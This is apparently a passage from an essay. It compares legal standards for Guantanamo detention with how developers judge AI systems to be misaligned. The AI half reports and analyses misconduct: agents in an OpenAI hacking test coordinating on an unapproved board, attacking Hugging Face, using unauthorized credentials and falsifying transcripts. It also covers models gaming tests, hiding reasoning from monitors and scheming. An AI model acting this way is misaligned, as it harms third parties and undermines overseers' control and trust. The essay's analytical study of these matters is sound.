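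She relied on *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), in which the Supreme Court accepted the government's position that the war with Germany was continuing three years after its surrender. A judge in Washington is badly placed to decide whether a war in Asia is over, so some deference makes sense. But the executive also holds the prisoners, and it can keep holding them by saying that the war goes on.

Moath al-Alwi, a Yemeni who grew up in Saudi Arabia, tested how far this deference goes. American forces had held him since shortly after his capture in December 2001. The government said that he had trained at a camp linked to the Taliban and joined a combat unit under an al-Qaeda official. He lost his first habeas case. In a second petition in 2015, he argued that the power to detain him had expired, without contesting the finding about his status.

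His first argument started from a warning in *Hamdi*. O'Connor had written that her understanding of the AUMF "may unravel" if the conflict turned out to be entirely unlike earlier wars. Al-Alwi said this had happened, given how long the war had lasted, how far it had spread and how many groups had joined it. Henderson (2018), in *Moath Al Alwi v. Donald Trump, et al*, rejected the argument for the appeals court on these grounds:

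- O'Connor had only raised a possibility.
- Neither the AUMF nor section 1021 limits how long detention may last while hostilities continue.
- Al-Alwi had found no rule of international law that requires an army to release fighters during a long war.
- He had asked the court to impose a limit without saying what it should be.

Henderson quoted *Ali*, the guesthouse case, on the last point. Kavanaugh had written in that case that judges should not devise a standard that gets stricter the longer detention lasts, unless a statute calls for it.

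Al-Alwi also argued that the war in which he was captured had ended. At the close of 2014, President Obama had announced the end of that campaign, Operation Enduring Freedom, and the United States had promised Afghanistan that its forces would not "conduct combat operations" there. Henderson answered that the campaign had changed its name but the fighting had continued. The agreement with Afghanistan allowed operations against terrorists, American aircraft had released 847 weapons there in 2015, and al-Alwi's own lawyer conceded that there was still "a shooting war". Al-Alwi also claimed that his detention violated due process, but the court refused to consider this because he had not raised it before the trial judge.

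Henderson's second answer is convincing because she deferred to the executive but also checked its claim against the record, which supported it. Her answer doesn't settle what a court should do if a President insists that a war is continuing when there is no fighting.

She was less convincing about the length of the war. A court could require a fresh reason for holding a man after many years without setting a fixed limit in advance. Any such limit, say fifteen years, would be arbitrary, and a judge who chose one would be doing Congress's work.

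The Supreme Court declined to hear al-Alwi's appeal in June 2019. In *Al-Alwi v. Trump*, Breyer (2019) agreed that *Hamdi* had left the question of perpetual detention open and wrote that it was "past time" to answer it. He observed that al-Alwi might spend the rest of his life in detention because of his status "a generation ago". Breyer wrote only for himself and did not say how he would decide the question.

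President Biden declared the war in Afghanistan over on 31 August 2021. Sullivan (2022) mentions the speech in *Muhammad Husayn v. Gates*, a case brought by Abu Zubaydah, whom the government was still holding as part of al-Qaeda and associated forces. The government can distinguish the war in Afghanistan from the wider conflict with al-Qaeda, and Mehta, ruling on Gul, deferred to its view that hostilities continued. The distinction is sound for men in al-Qaeda, but much weaker for someone who served only with the Taliban. The rule of deference also doesn't settle whether a judge should defer to the President's speech or to his lawyers' brief.

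A war between states usually ends when one government surrenders or both sign a peace agreement, and a captured soldier can hope for that day. Gul's group had a leader who could make peace with a government. It is hard to imagine al-Qaeda doing the same, and no one can announce that the AUMF's stated purpose, preventing future terrorism by the people behind the September 11 attacks, has been achieved.

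### Israel's rule on individual threat

Henderson faulted al-Alwi for proposing no alternative rule, but Israel had adopted one in 2002. Its Incarceration of Unlawful Combatants Law covers people who do not qualify as prisoners of war and who either take part in hostilities against Israel, directly or indirectly, or belong to a force that does. That definition resembles the American standard, but the law also requires the army's chief of staff to have reasonable cause to believe that releasing the person would harm the state's security. As first enacted, it required a district judge to review the detention within two weeks, with another review every six months.

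As long as the detainee's force is still fighting, the statute also requires a court to presume that releasing him would harm security unless he proves otherwise. On its face, this is close to the American rule, except that the detainee may try to rebut the presumption.

Israel's Supreme Court interpreted the statute in *A and B v. State of Israel* (2008), a case about two men from Gaza whom the government linked to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Dorit Beinisch, the court's president, held that the government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular detainee is a threat. A remote or marginal connection to the fighting would not be enough. The government said it did not in practice rely on the presumption, so she left open how far it could do so. She upheld the detention of both men.

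The practical difference is fairly small, because a man's role in a group can itself be the evidence that he is dangerous. An active Hezbollah commander would lose a challenge to his detention in either the United States or Israel. Awad would have had a better case in Israel. Robertson had found only that he was part of al-Qaeda "for some period of time", and Awad could have argued before a judge every six months that a man with one leg was unlikely to be a threat. Beinisch also thought that evidence strong enough to justify a first detention order might not justify holding someone years later.

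In fairness to Henderson, Israel's judges were interpreting a statute that mentions harm to security, while the one she had to interpret mentions only the end of hostilities. A promise of review also guarantees little in an emergency. After October 2023, Israel temporarily amended its law to postpone the first judicial review, and it held far more people under that law.

### The Periodic Review Board

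The US executive branch considers a detainee's current threat in its own proceedings. President Obama ordered a review of every Guantanamo detainee in 2009 and established the Periodic Review Board by a further order in 2011. The Intercept (2016) reported that the board's members come from the departments of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Justice, among other bodies. They decide whether a man's detention "remains necessary to protect against a continuing significant threat" to American security.

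Close Guantánamo's *The Full List of Guantánamo Prisoners Facing Periodic Review Boards* describes two kinds of review. In a full review, the detainee can speak to the Board by video link. Between full reviews, officials look through his file every six months for new information.

The Board started work in November 2013, and its early decisions are the best evidence on whether membership is a good guide to danger. An earlier government task force had classed about two thirds of the men under review as too dangerous to release and recommended the rest for trial. In 2016 Eurasia Review counted 62 decisions in which the Board, after considering the men individually, had approved 34 for release and kept 28 in detention.

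This shows that a finding of membership, even combined with an official rating of high danger, did not settle whether the government thought a man had to stay in detention. It does not show that the task force was wrong. Some of the men may have changed, and the Board could approve a transfer because another country had agreed to watch them. The administration also wanted to close the prison, which may have made its officials more willing to clear people.

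Al-Bihani was one of the men the Board cleared, finding in 2014 that his detention was no longer necessary. The court had held in 2010 that he was detainable, and the facts of his service with the brigade had not changed since. He remained at Guantanamo until January 2017, when the United States sent him to Oman. Awad had gone there a year earlier. The United States returned Bensayah to Algeria in December 2013, although he had told the court that he used false papers to avoid being sent there. The executive transferred all three men without a court order for their release.

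The Board can also assess danger separately from the seriousness of the original accusation. In February 2022 it cleared Mohammed al-Qahtani, whom the government suspected of being the intended twentieth hijacker of September 11. According to TRT World's *Mentally ill Guantanamo detainee 'eligible for transfer' to Saudi Arabia*, the Board cited his severely compromised mental health and his family's support, and recommended surveillance and travel restrictions. A habeas judge who found that al-Qahtani had been part of al-Qaeda could not have considered any of this.

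#### What clearance is worth

The Board can clear a man to leave, but it cannot make the government release him. Amnesty International USA's *Transfer the Three People Cleared to Leave Guantánamo* (2026) reported in August that three of the 15 men still at the prison had received unanimous clearance years before. All three need another country to take them in. Reprieve (2019), a legal charity that represents detainees and calls the Board flawed, had earlier counted five cleared men among the 40 then at Guantánamo, and blamed the first Trump administration's inaction. The Board cleared Gul in October 2021, shortly before Mehta ruled, according to Reprieve's *Close Guantánamo In the news*. But only Mehta's court ruling legally required the government to release him.

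The Board's reasoning when it keeps someone in detention is also a problem. In September 2025 it decided to keep holding Mustafa al-Uzaybi. The Periodic Review Board's *Unclassified Summary of Final Determination* (2025) cites his long history with al-Qaeda and the Board's inability to judge his current mindset, because he had declined to take part. On the same day the Board decided to keep holding Muhammad Rahim, citing his work as a translator, courier and operative for al-Qaeda's leaders.

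A man's history is relevant to what he may do next, and these two men seem to have held far more important roles than a brigade cook. But the courts don't examine danger because they take membership as a sufficient sign of it, and the Board can then infer danger largely from the same membership. If it does, nobody has assessed the man as he is now. Al-Uzaybi could have given the Board more information by attending, though a prisoner who expects to lose may see little point in it.

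Good behaviour can count against a detainee. In 2016 an official told the Board that Abu Zubaydah had used his time at Guantanamo to "hone his organizational skills" and study how Americans run a prison, which the official thought would help him if he chose to return to terrorism (The Intercept, 2016). That may be true, but every prisoner learns something about his prison, so this reasoning would strengthen the case for detaining anyone the longer he is held.

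#### Abu Zubaydah's hearing

Abu Zubaydah, who led the men in Ali's guesthouse, is the clearest example of a detainee whose membership in al-Qaeda remains in doubt after more than two decades. The United States once described him as one of the group's most senior figures but later dropped that claim. The CIA tortured him in secret prisons before sending him to Guantanamo in 2006, and the government has never charged him.

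The Board kept him in detention in 2016 because of his past activities, which included "probably" serving as one of bin Laden's most trusted facilitators. It did so "regardless of his claim that he was not a formal member" (quoted in VICE News). By mid-2024 it had reviewed his case nine times, at a hearing or on paper, and each time decided to continue his detention, according to The Intercept (2024).

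It heard him again on 17 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Man accused of ties to Bin Laden and tortured after 9/11* reports that the government's official still said he had "probably" been one of bin Laden's trusted facilitators. His lawyer, Annika Conrad, and his government-assigned representative both accepted that he had known bin Laden but denied that he had joined al-Qaeda. Conrad said he had turned down bin Laden's direct request to work for the group. She also said that the chief military prosecutor thought charges unlikely and that her client would accept continuous monitoring if released.

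If bin Laden asked Abu Zubaydah to join al-Qaeda and he refused, that is strong evidence that he was not part of it, since neither man can have thought Abu Zubaydah already belonged. This would not necessarily free him, because the government also alleges that he belonged to an associated force and that he substantially supported al-Qaeda, and a man can do either without working for bin Laden. The Board does not need to choose among these theories, because it only has to decide whether he is a threat. But it has inferred the threat from a role that the government calls only probable.

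The Board issued no ruling that day. Its previous decision took almost 18 months, according to *It's 24 Years Since the U.S. Torture Program Began* (Worthington, 2026). He had a hearing in June 2024, and in December 2025 the Board announced, without giving a reason, that it would keep him detained.

### Released men who fought again

The government does publish evidence on what released detainees went on to do. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, counts those who "reengage" in terrorism or insurgency, and sorts them into two groups:

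- **Confirmed.** A preponderance of the information identifies the man as directly involved in terrorist or insurgent activity.
- **Suspected.** The reports of his involvement are plausible, but unverified or from a single source.

The activity can be planning or carrying out an attack, or paying or recruiting for one. Anti-American statements alone do not count.

Of the 714 men the United States had transferred from Guantanamo by January 2017, the office listed 121 (16.9 per cent) as confirmed of reengaging and 87 (12.2 per cent) as suspected. The often-cited rate of nearly 30 per cent combines the two groups, which gives single-source reports the same weight as confirmed cases. The word "reengage" is also misleading, because it would include a man whom the military held by mistake and who first took up arms after his release.

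About one in six released men was confirmed to have fought again. A government might reasonably consider that too many, but it is far too few to show that a typical detainee would return to fighting. The true number may be higher, since some may have returned undetected.

The rate was also much lower for men released later. Of the 532 men who left before President Obama's inauguration, the office listed 113 as confirmed, or 21 per cent. Of the 182 who left afterwards, it listed 8, or 4 per cent. The later group had had less time to return to fighting, which makes its rate look better by comparison. But those men had also had a more careful review, and many went to countries that had agreed to monitor them.

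These figures don't measure the danger of the men the United States kept, because officials did not choose at random whom to release. Where they released the men who seemed safest, those left behind are probably more dangerous than the figures suggest. But nationality and diplomacy also affected their choices. Many Saudis and Afghans went home in the early years, while Yemenis stayed because officials did not trust conditions in Yemen, so a Yemeni could remain long after a more dangerous Saudi had left.

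Age makes the comparison even harder. *Guantanamo Bay now a 'geriatric prison' after nearly 25 years* (Brest, 2026) describes how the remaining inmates have grown old there. Most of the men in the count were many years younger when they left, so their record is little help in predicting what Abu Zubaydah would do at 55, with one eye and, according to his lawyer, frequent trouble recalling words.

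## Calling an AI system misaligned

A judge in a Guantanamo case uses signs such as a rifle, a stay in a guesthouse or a false name to decide whether a man belongs to a dangerous class. People who build and test AI systems make a similar judgment when they call a system misaligned, which broadly means that its aims or conduct differ from what its developers or users intend. Nobody can observe an aim directly, so developers and testers rely on the system's test answers, its use of tools and the text it writes while working through a problem. If they decide that the system is misaligned, its developer may restrict, retrain or withdraw it.

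The detention cases suggest four questions about the label:

1. What makes a system misaligned?
2. Which signs prove it, and how strongly?
3. Does anyone have to show separately that the system is dangerous?
4. What would justify removing the label?

### Bad answers, hidden aims and exceeding instructions

Researchers use "misaligned" to describe at least three things, one of which is giving bad answers. In studies of emergent misalignment, they train a language model further on a narrow set of examples, and its answers then get worse on a wide range of other questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect with alignment scores on a set of evaluation questions. This use of the word doesn't require any claim about the model's goals.

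*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines research on AI "scheming", which the field defines as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". The paper describes a misaligned goal as one that diverges from human goals, perhaps because it breaks laws or social norms, or perhaps only because the researchers find it undesirable. A scheming system might pursue such a goal without instructions, use deception to hide it, and try to influence its own training.

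"Misaligned" can also mean acting beyond what anyone authorized. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks, made the attack during a test of their hacking skills. The test instructions specified which flaw each agent should use against its target program, and Hugging Face was not a target. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, calls this a misalignment incident.

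The same system can be misaligned in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug and forbids it to change the program's tests. The assistant fails to fix the bug, changes a test so that the program passes, and reports the change. It has disobeyed its instructions but hidden nothing, and it might score very well on a set of ethical questions. A system with a hidden aim might also score very well, and might obey every instruction until it had a chance to act on that aim.

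The appeals court's functional test, which judges membership by conduct, is closest to the third meaning. Both have the advantage that people can check what an agent did more easily than what it wanted. But one term should not have to cover several grounds, as "part of" did once the government stopped arguing that Bensayah had supported al-Qaeda. A developer can avoid this by saying which kind of misalignment it has found.

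### Scores, anecdotes and controls

Someone has to choose a cut-off before a score becomes a label, and the result can depend heavily on the questions. Zhang and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across evaluation questions. Suppose a model answers ten questions a hundred times each. On two of them, 60 of the 100 answers fall below the researchers' cut-off, and on the other eight none do, so the overall rate is 12 per cent. A test using only the first two questions would give 60 per cent, and a test using only the other eight would give zero.

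Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity as it read a question before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that some of the unevenness comes from what was already in the model. A rate of misaligned answers is therefore not very informative unless the researchers also report the questions, the cut-off and the same model's scores before the training.

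The evidence for hidden aims is harder to interpret. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. Later the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee and counted the signs. He found that the researchers had been prompting the animal without noticing.

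Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** A well-known story has GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, trying to hire a worker online and posing as a blind person so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing.
- **Missing controls.** In one experiment, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. That result is also what one would expect from models that simply follow instructions.
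- **Unclear theory.** Some researchers count harmful behaviour as scheming even when they asked for it. Others count it only if the model produced it unprompted.
- **Exaggerated language.** Papers describe models as "pretending" or "willing" when the experiments do not rule out simpler explanations.

They use a chess study to show how a loose definition can inflate a count. OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games against a strong chess program, which they accept was hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. An unexpected move may just be a bad one, much as Hussain's months in missionary mosques may have been innocent.

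The critique has limits, and the critics acknowledge some of them. One documented case can show that a system is able to do something, even if it doesn't show how often the system does it. The critics reply that a single case may be due to chance, as when a tennis player wrongly calls a ball out once, and that researchers have to see whether the behaviour recurs. This is true of a system's tendencies, but a developer deciding what access to give a system also needs to know what it can do.

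In 2025 they complained, among other things, that researchers had invented elaborate stories in which bad behaviour was the obvious next step. The attack on Hugging Face is much better evidence in this respect, because the target was a real company and the test instructions ruled out the method. But the agents were taking a hacking test, and many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. METR thinks the impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Comparing these agents with copies of the same model that had solvable tasks would help show how much this mattered.

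### How METR counted 700 participants

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and METR counts about 700 of those agents as participants in the attack.

The number came from an AI classifier. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They told GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to pick out entries in which an agent attacked Hugging Face or did something "clearly instrumental" to the attack, such as looking online for exposed login credentials. For each entry it picked, the model explained what was happening and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5.

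This is in effect a functional test, since it counts agents by what they did, whether or not they had orders. METR had an AI model sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the model found a direct assignment or division of labour in only 25. If METR had required proof of orders, it would probably have missed most of the others.

Because METR judged agents by their conduct, it also avoided treating every agent on the board as an attacker. One agent read about the attack, called it malicious in its written reasoning and decided to stay out. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it was not authorized to use. A test based on association would have classed these two together.

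"Clearly instrumental" is a more informative standard than Ginsburg's "sufficiently involved" because it depends on what an act contributed to the attack. But METR sets no minimum amount of activity and acknowledges that some agents may have taken part only briefly. An agent that searched for credentials once and then returned to its own task would count the same as one that spent a day coordinating others. This way of counting is fine for measuring how far the attack spread, but it would be a poor basis for treating all 700 agents alike.

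The share of agents that took part also depends on which agents one includes:

| Group | Share that took part in the attack |
|---|---|
| The 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack | Over 90 per cent |
| The roughly 1,200 agents that used the board | About 58 per cent |
| The tens of thousands that OpenAI launched | At most about 3.5 per cent, if there were 20,000 or more |

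None of these figures measures how often the model behaves this way in general. The agents that found the board had mostly received impossible tasks, and the low figure in the last row includes agents that never learned of the attack. The first row is the best evidence of what an agent would do when it saw others attacking, but the agents in that row had already spent hours on a board devoted largely to cheating.

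#### The classifier as a witness

METR believes that about 5 per cent of the attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it used as a classifier. The rest came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, and noticed that it often took the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

The government had a similar problem with al Joudi, the captured fighter who named Awad, but a list from an al-Qaeda camp supported his account. METR had some comparable support in its estimate that, by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. This makes large-scale participation very likely, but it doesn't confirm that any particular agent took part. To confirm that, a person would have to read the entries the classifier picked. METR's team of three read many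 transcript passages in their six days at OpenAI, but they admit they had to rely substantially on the AI analysis.

They also found mistakes in their other searches. A search for agents that had falsified their own transcripts found 96 but missed several known cases. Another, for agents that considered alerting a human, returned ten results, of which three to six were genuine. METR gives no error rate for the count of 700, so that number is best treated as a good estimate of scale rather than a count of proven participants.

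### What a flag is worth

False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a developer has 1,000 AI systems, of which 50 are misaligned by some agreed definition. It has a test that catches 90 per cent of the misaligned systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not misaligned | 95 | 855 | 950 |
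| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The test flags 140 systems, of which 45, or 32 per cent, are misaligned. A flag alone would therefore not prove to a court by a preponderance of the evidence that a system is misaligned, even though the test sounds accurate. False alarms outnumber correct ones because far more of the tested systems are aligned than misaligned.

The same test's flags would be much more reliable where the behaviour is common. If 60 per cent of a group took part in an attack, about 93 per cent of the agents flagged by a classifier with these error rates would be real participants. This is a reason to trust METR's count of attackers more than its search for the few agents that thought of alerting someone.

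A second test can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it will flag about 40 of the 45 misaligned systems again but only about 10 of the 95 sound ones. A system that fails both tests then has about an 81 per cent chance of being misaligned. But if the second test uses much the same questions as the first, it may wrongly flag the same 95 systems and add almost no information.

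Critics of the functional test complained that it allowed weak facts to accumulate. The same can happen in judging an AI system when several signs of misalignment come from one badly designed scenario. A developer can reduce the problem by deciding before testing which results would count as evidence of misalignment and how many independent results it needs.

### The cost of missing a dangerous system

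The preponderance standard treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, but for AI systems they may not be. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. If that is right, waiting to act until misalignment is more likely than not could be a terrible policy.

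Let *p* be the probability that a system is misaligned, *M* the cost of leaving a misaligned system unrestricted, and *R* the cost of restricting a sound one. Restricting the system is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *R*.

If the two errors are equally bad, restriction is worthwhile only when *p* is above one half. For a flagged system in the example, *p* is 45/140, so restriction is worthwhile if missing a misaligned system is more than about 2.1 times as bad as restricting a sound one. Many people would accept that for a system that could attack companies.

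But if *M* is large enough, the same argument supports restricting even the systems that passed the test. Five of those 860 systems are misaligned, so if missing a misaligned system is more than 171 times as bad as a needless restriction, the developer should restrict all 860. The test would then no longer affect the decision, and a developer who wanted to use any system would need a better test or a less burdensome precaution.

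Summerfield and colleagues consider the objection that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. They answer that letting the stakes affect how researchers assess evidence leads to groupthink and confirmation bias. They are right about assessing evidence, but the stakes should still affect what developers do with the result. A developer can report honestly that a system is 32 per cent likely to be misaligned and still restrict it.

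Judge Silberman's remarks in *Esmail* about how his colleagues really decided show why it helps to keep these apart. If the judges were applying a lower threshold than the official one, nobody could tell how low it was or argue for a different one. A developer can publish a different threshold for each action it might take. A flag might be enough for closer monitoring and more tests, while permanently withdrawing a system would need stronger evidence. A habeas judge has less choice, because the detainee either stays in detention or goes free.

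### Danger as a separate finding

The appeals court let the government detain members without a finding that they were dangerous. Treating misalignment the same way would be a mistake, because a system can be misaligned or dangerous without being both.

Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a system's propensity to do something from its capability to do it, and are most concerned about systems with both. A small chatbot that recommends poisoning a neighbour is misaligned in the sense that it gives bad answers. If it has no tools and can provide less information about poisons than a library book, it poses little danger, though it might still encourage a disturbed user. Summerfield and colleagues think capability without propensity is a risk of a different order because people can tell a compliant system what to do. But a capable system that does whatever anyone asks would be dangerous if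 a criminal used it.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did break into a company, so we don't have to infer all of the danger they pose. It is less clear whether they would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller investigations to cover it.

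The transcripts contain some evidence of restraint. When one agent asked the others for permission to email a dataset's owner, another vetoed the message as social engineering, and the first complied. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. A serious assessment of danger would have to vary the potential harm and the opportunity to cause it, and see where the agents stopped. The court did not assess Awad's dangerousness in this way.

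### Removing the label

Courts had trouble saying how a man could leave al-Qaeda, which has no formal discharge. A developer should have an easier time telling whether a system is still misaligned, because it can retrain the system and test it again, though it still has to decide what result would be convincing.

Passing the original test is weak evidence if the developer trained the system on that test or on something like it. The training may have removed the behaviour only in the situations it covered. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study suggesting that models learned to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning when researchers monitored it to prevent cheating. Better evidence would come from testing the system in situations that weren't used in the retraining, and from an account of what caused the behaviour.

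According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its August report covered neither question, so it gives no basis for deciding when the models involved would be safe to use again.

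It is reasonable to make the developer prove that the problem is gone. In the detention cases, shifting the burden to the prisoner was often unfair because a man held at Guantanamo could not collect evidence about his life in, say, Karachi. But the developer has the model, the training records and the computers to run new tests, so it can supply the proof much more easily than outsiders can find it.

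A label based on hidden aims is especially hard to remove, because bad behaviour confirms it and someone can say that a system behaving well is hiding its aims. Abu Zubaydah's good behaviour at Guantanamo counted against him in much the same way.

Good behaviour should still count as evidence against the label "misaligned", but how much should depend on how well the system could tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers have found that models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations. Summerfield and colleagues caution that this is different from a model recognizing that it is being tested itself. To keep the label open to challenge, a developer would have to say in advance which results would count as evidence against a hidden aim.

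### Where the comparison with prisoners fails

A developer can measure an AI system's tendencies by putting it in the same situation a thousand times, then changing one detail and running it again. A court could only infer Awad's tendencies from a few past events, since it could not send him back to Mirwais Hospital to see whether he would join the fighters again. There is therefore less excuse for relying on anecdotes about an AI system, except when an incident is so recent or unusual that no one has had time to repeat it.

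In practice, the developer controls whether anyone else can run the model. METR could not run the research model that made up most of the attackers because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and had closed it to its own researchers as well. That was a sensible precaution after an attack, but it left METR with only the records of what had already happened, much like a judge in a habeas case.

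Another difference is that the agents were largely copies of one model. Courts try not to judge a man by his associates, because two men in the same guesthouse can have very different histories and intentions. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, so what one copy does is strong evidence of what another would do in the same circumstances. About 95 per cent of the 700 attackers were the same model responding to similar situations, so they were not like 700 separate recruits who each chose to join.

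At least one of the copies refused to take part, though, so the label "misaligned" can apply to a model or to a single run of it, meaning one agent's work on one task. Investigators need only a run's transcript to show that it exceeded its instructions. To call the model misaligned, they need to know how often its runs do this and in what conditions. The agent that refused was not misaligned in that run. A developer would still have good reason to restrict the model it came from, although it would be unjust to hold a man because most of his companions were guilty.

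That difference depends partly on whether restricting an AI system wrongs anyone. *AI Welfare Risks*, a paper that builds on work by Jeff Sebo, Rob Long and others, argues that near-future systems may have welfare, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and restrictions on behaviour could harm them. It accepts that concern for AI welfare partly conflicts with AI safety. The question is unsettled, and a system's interests, if it has any, might be very unlike a prisoner's. For example, pausing a system may not harm it the way confinement harms a person.

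Uncertainty about AI welfare affects *R*, the loss from restricting an aligned system. If AI systems have no interests, *R* is mainly the value of the lost work, and a developer can reasonably restrict the 95 wrongly flagged systems to stop the 45 misaligned ones. If they do, *R* is higher, and the developer has more reason to prefer precautions it can reverse, such as storing a model instead of deleting it.
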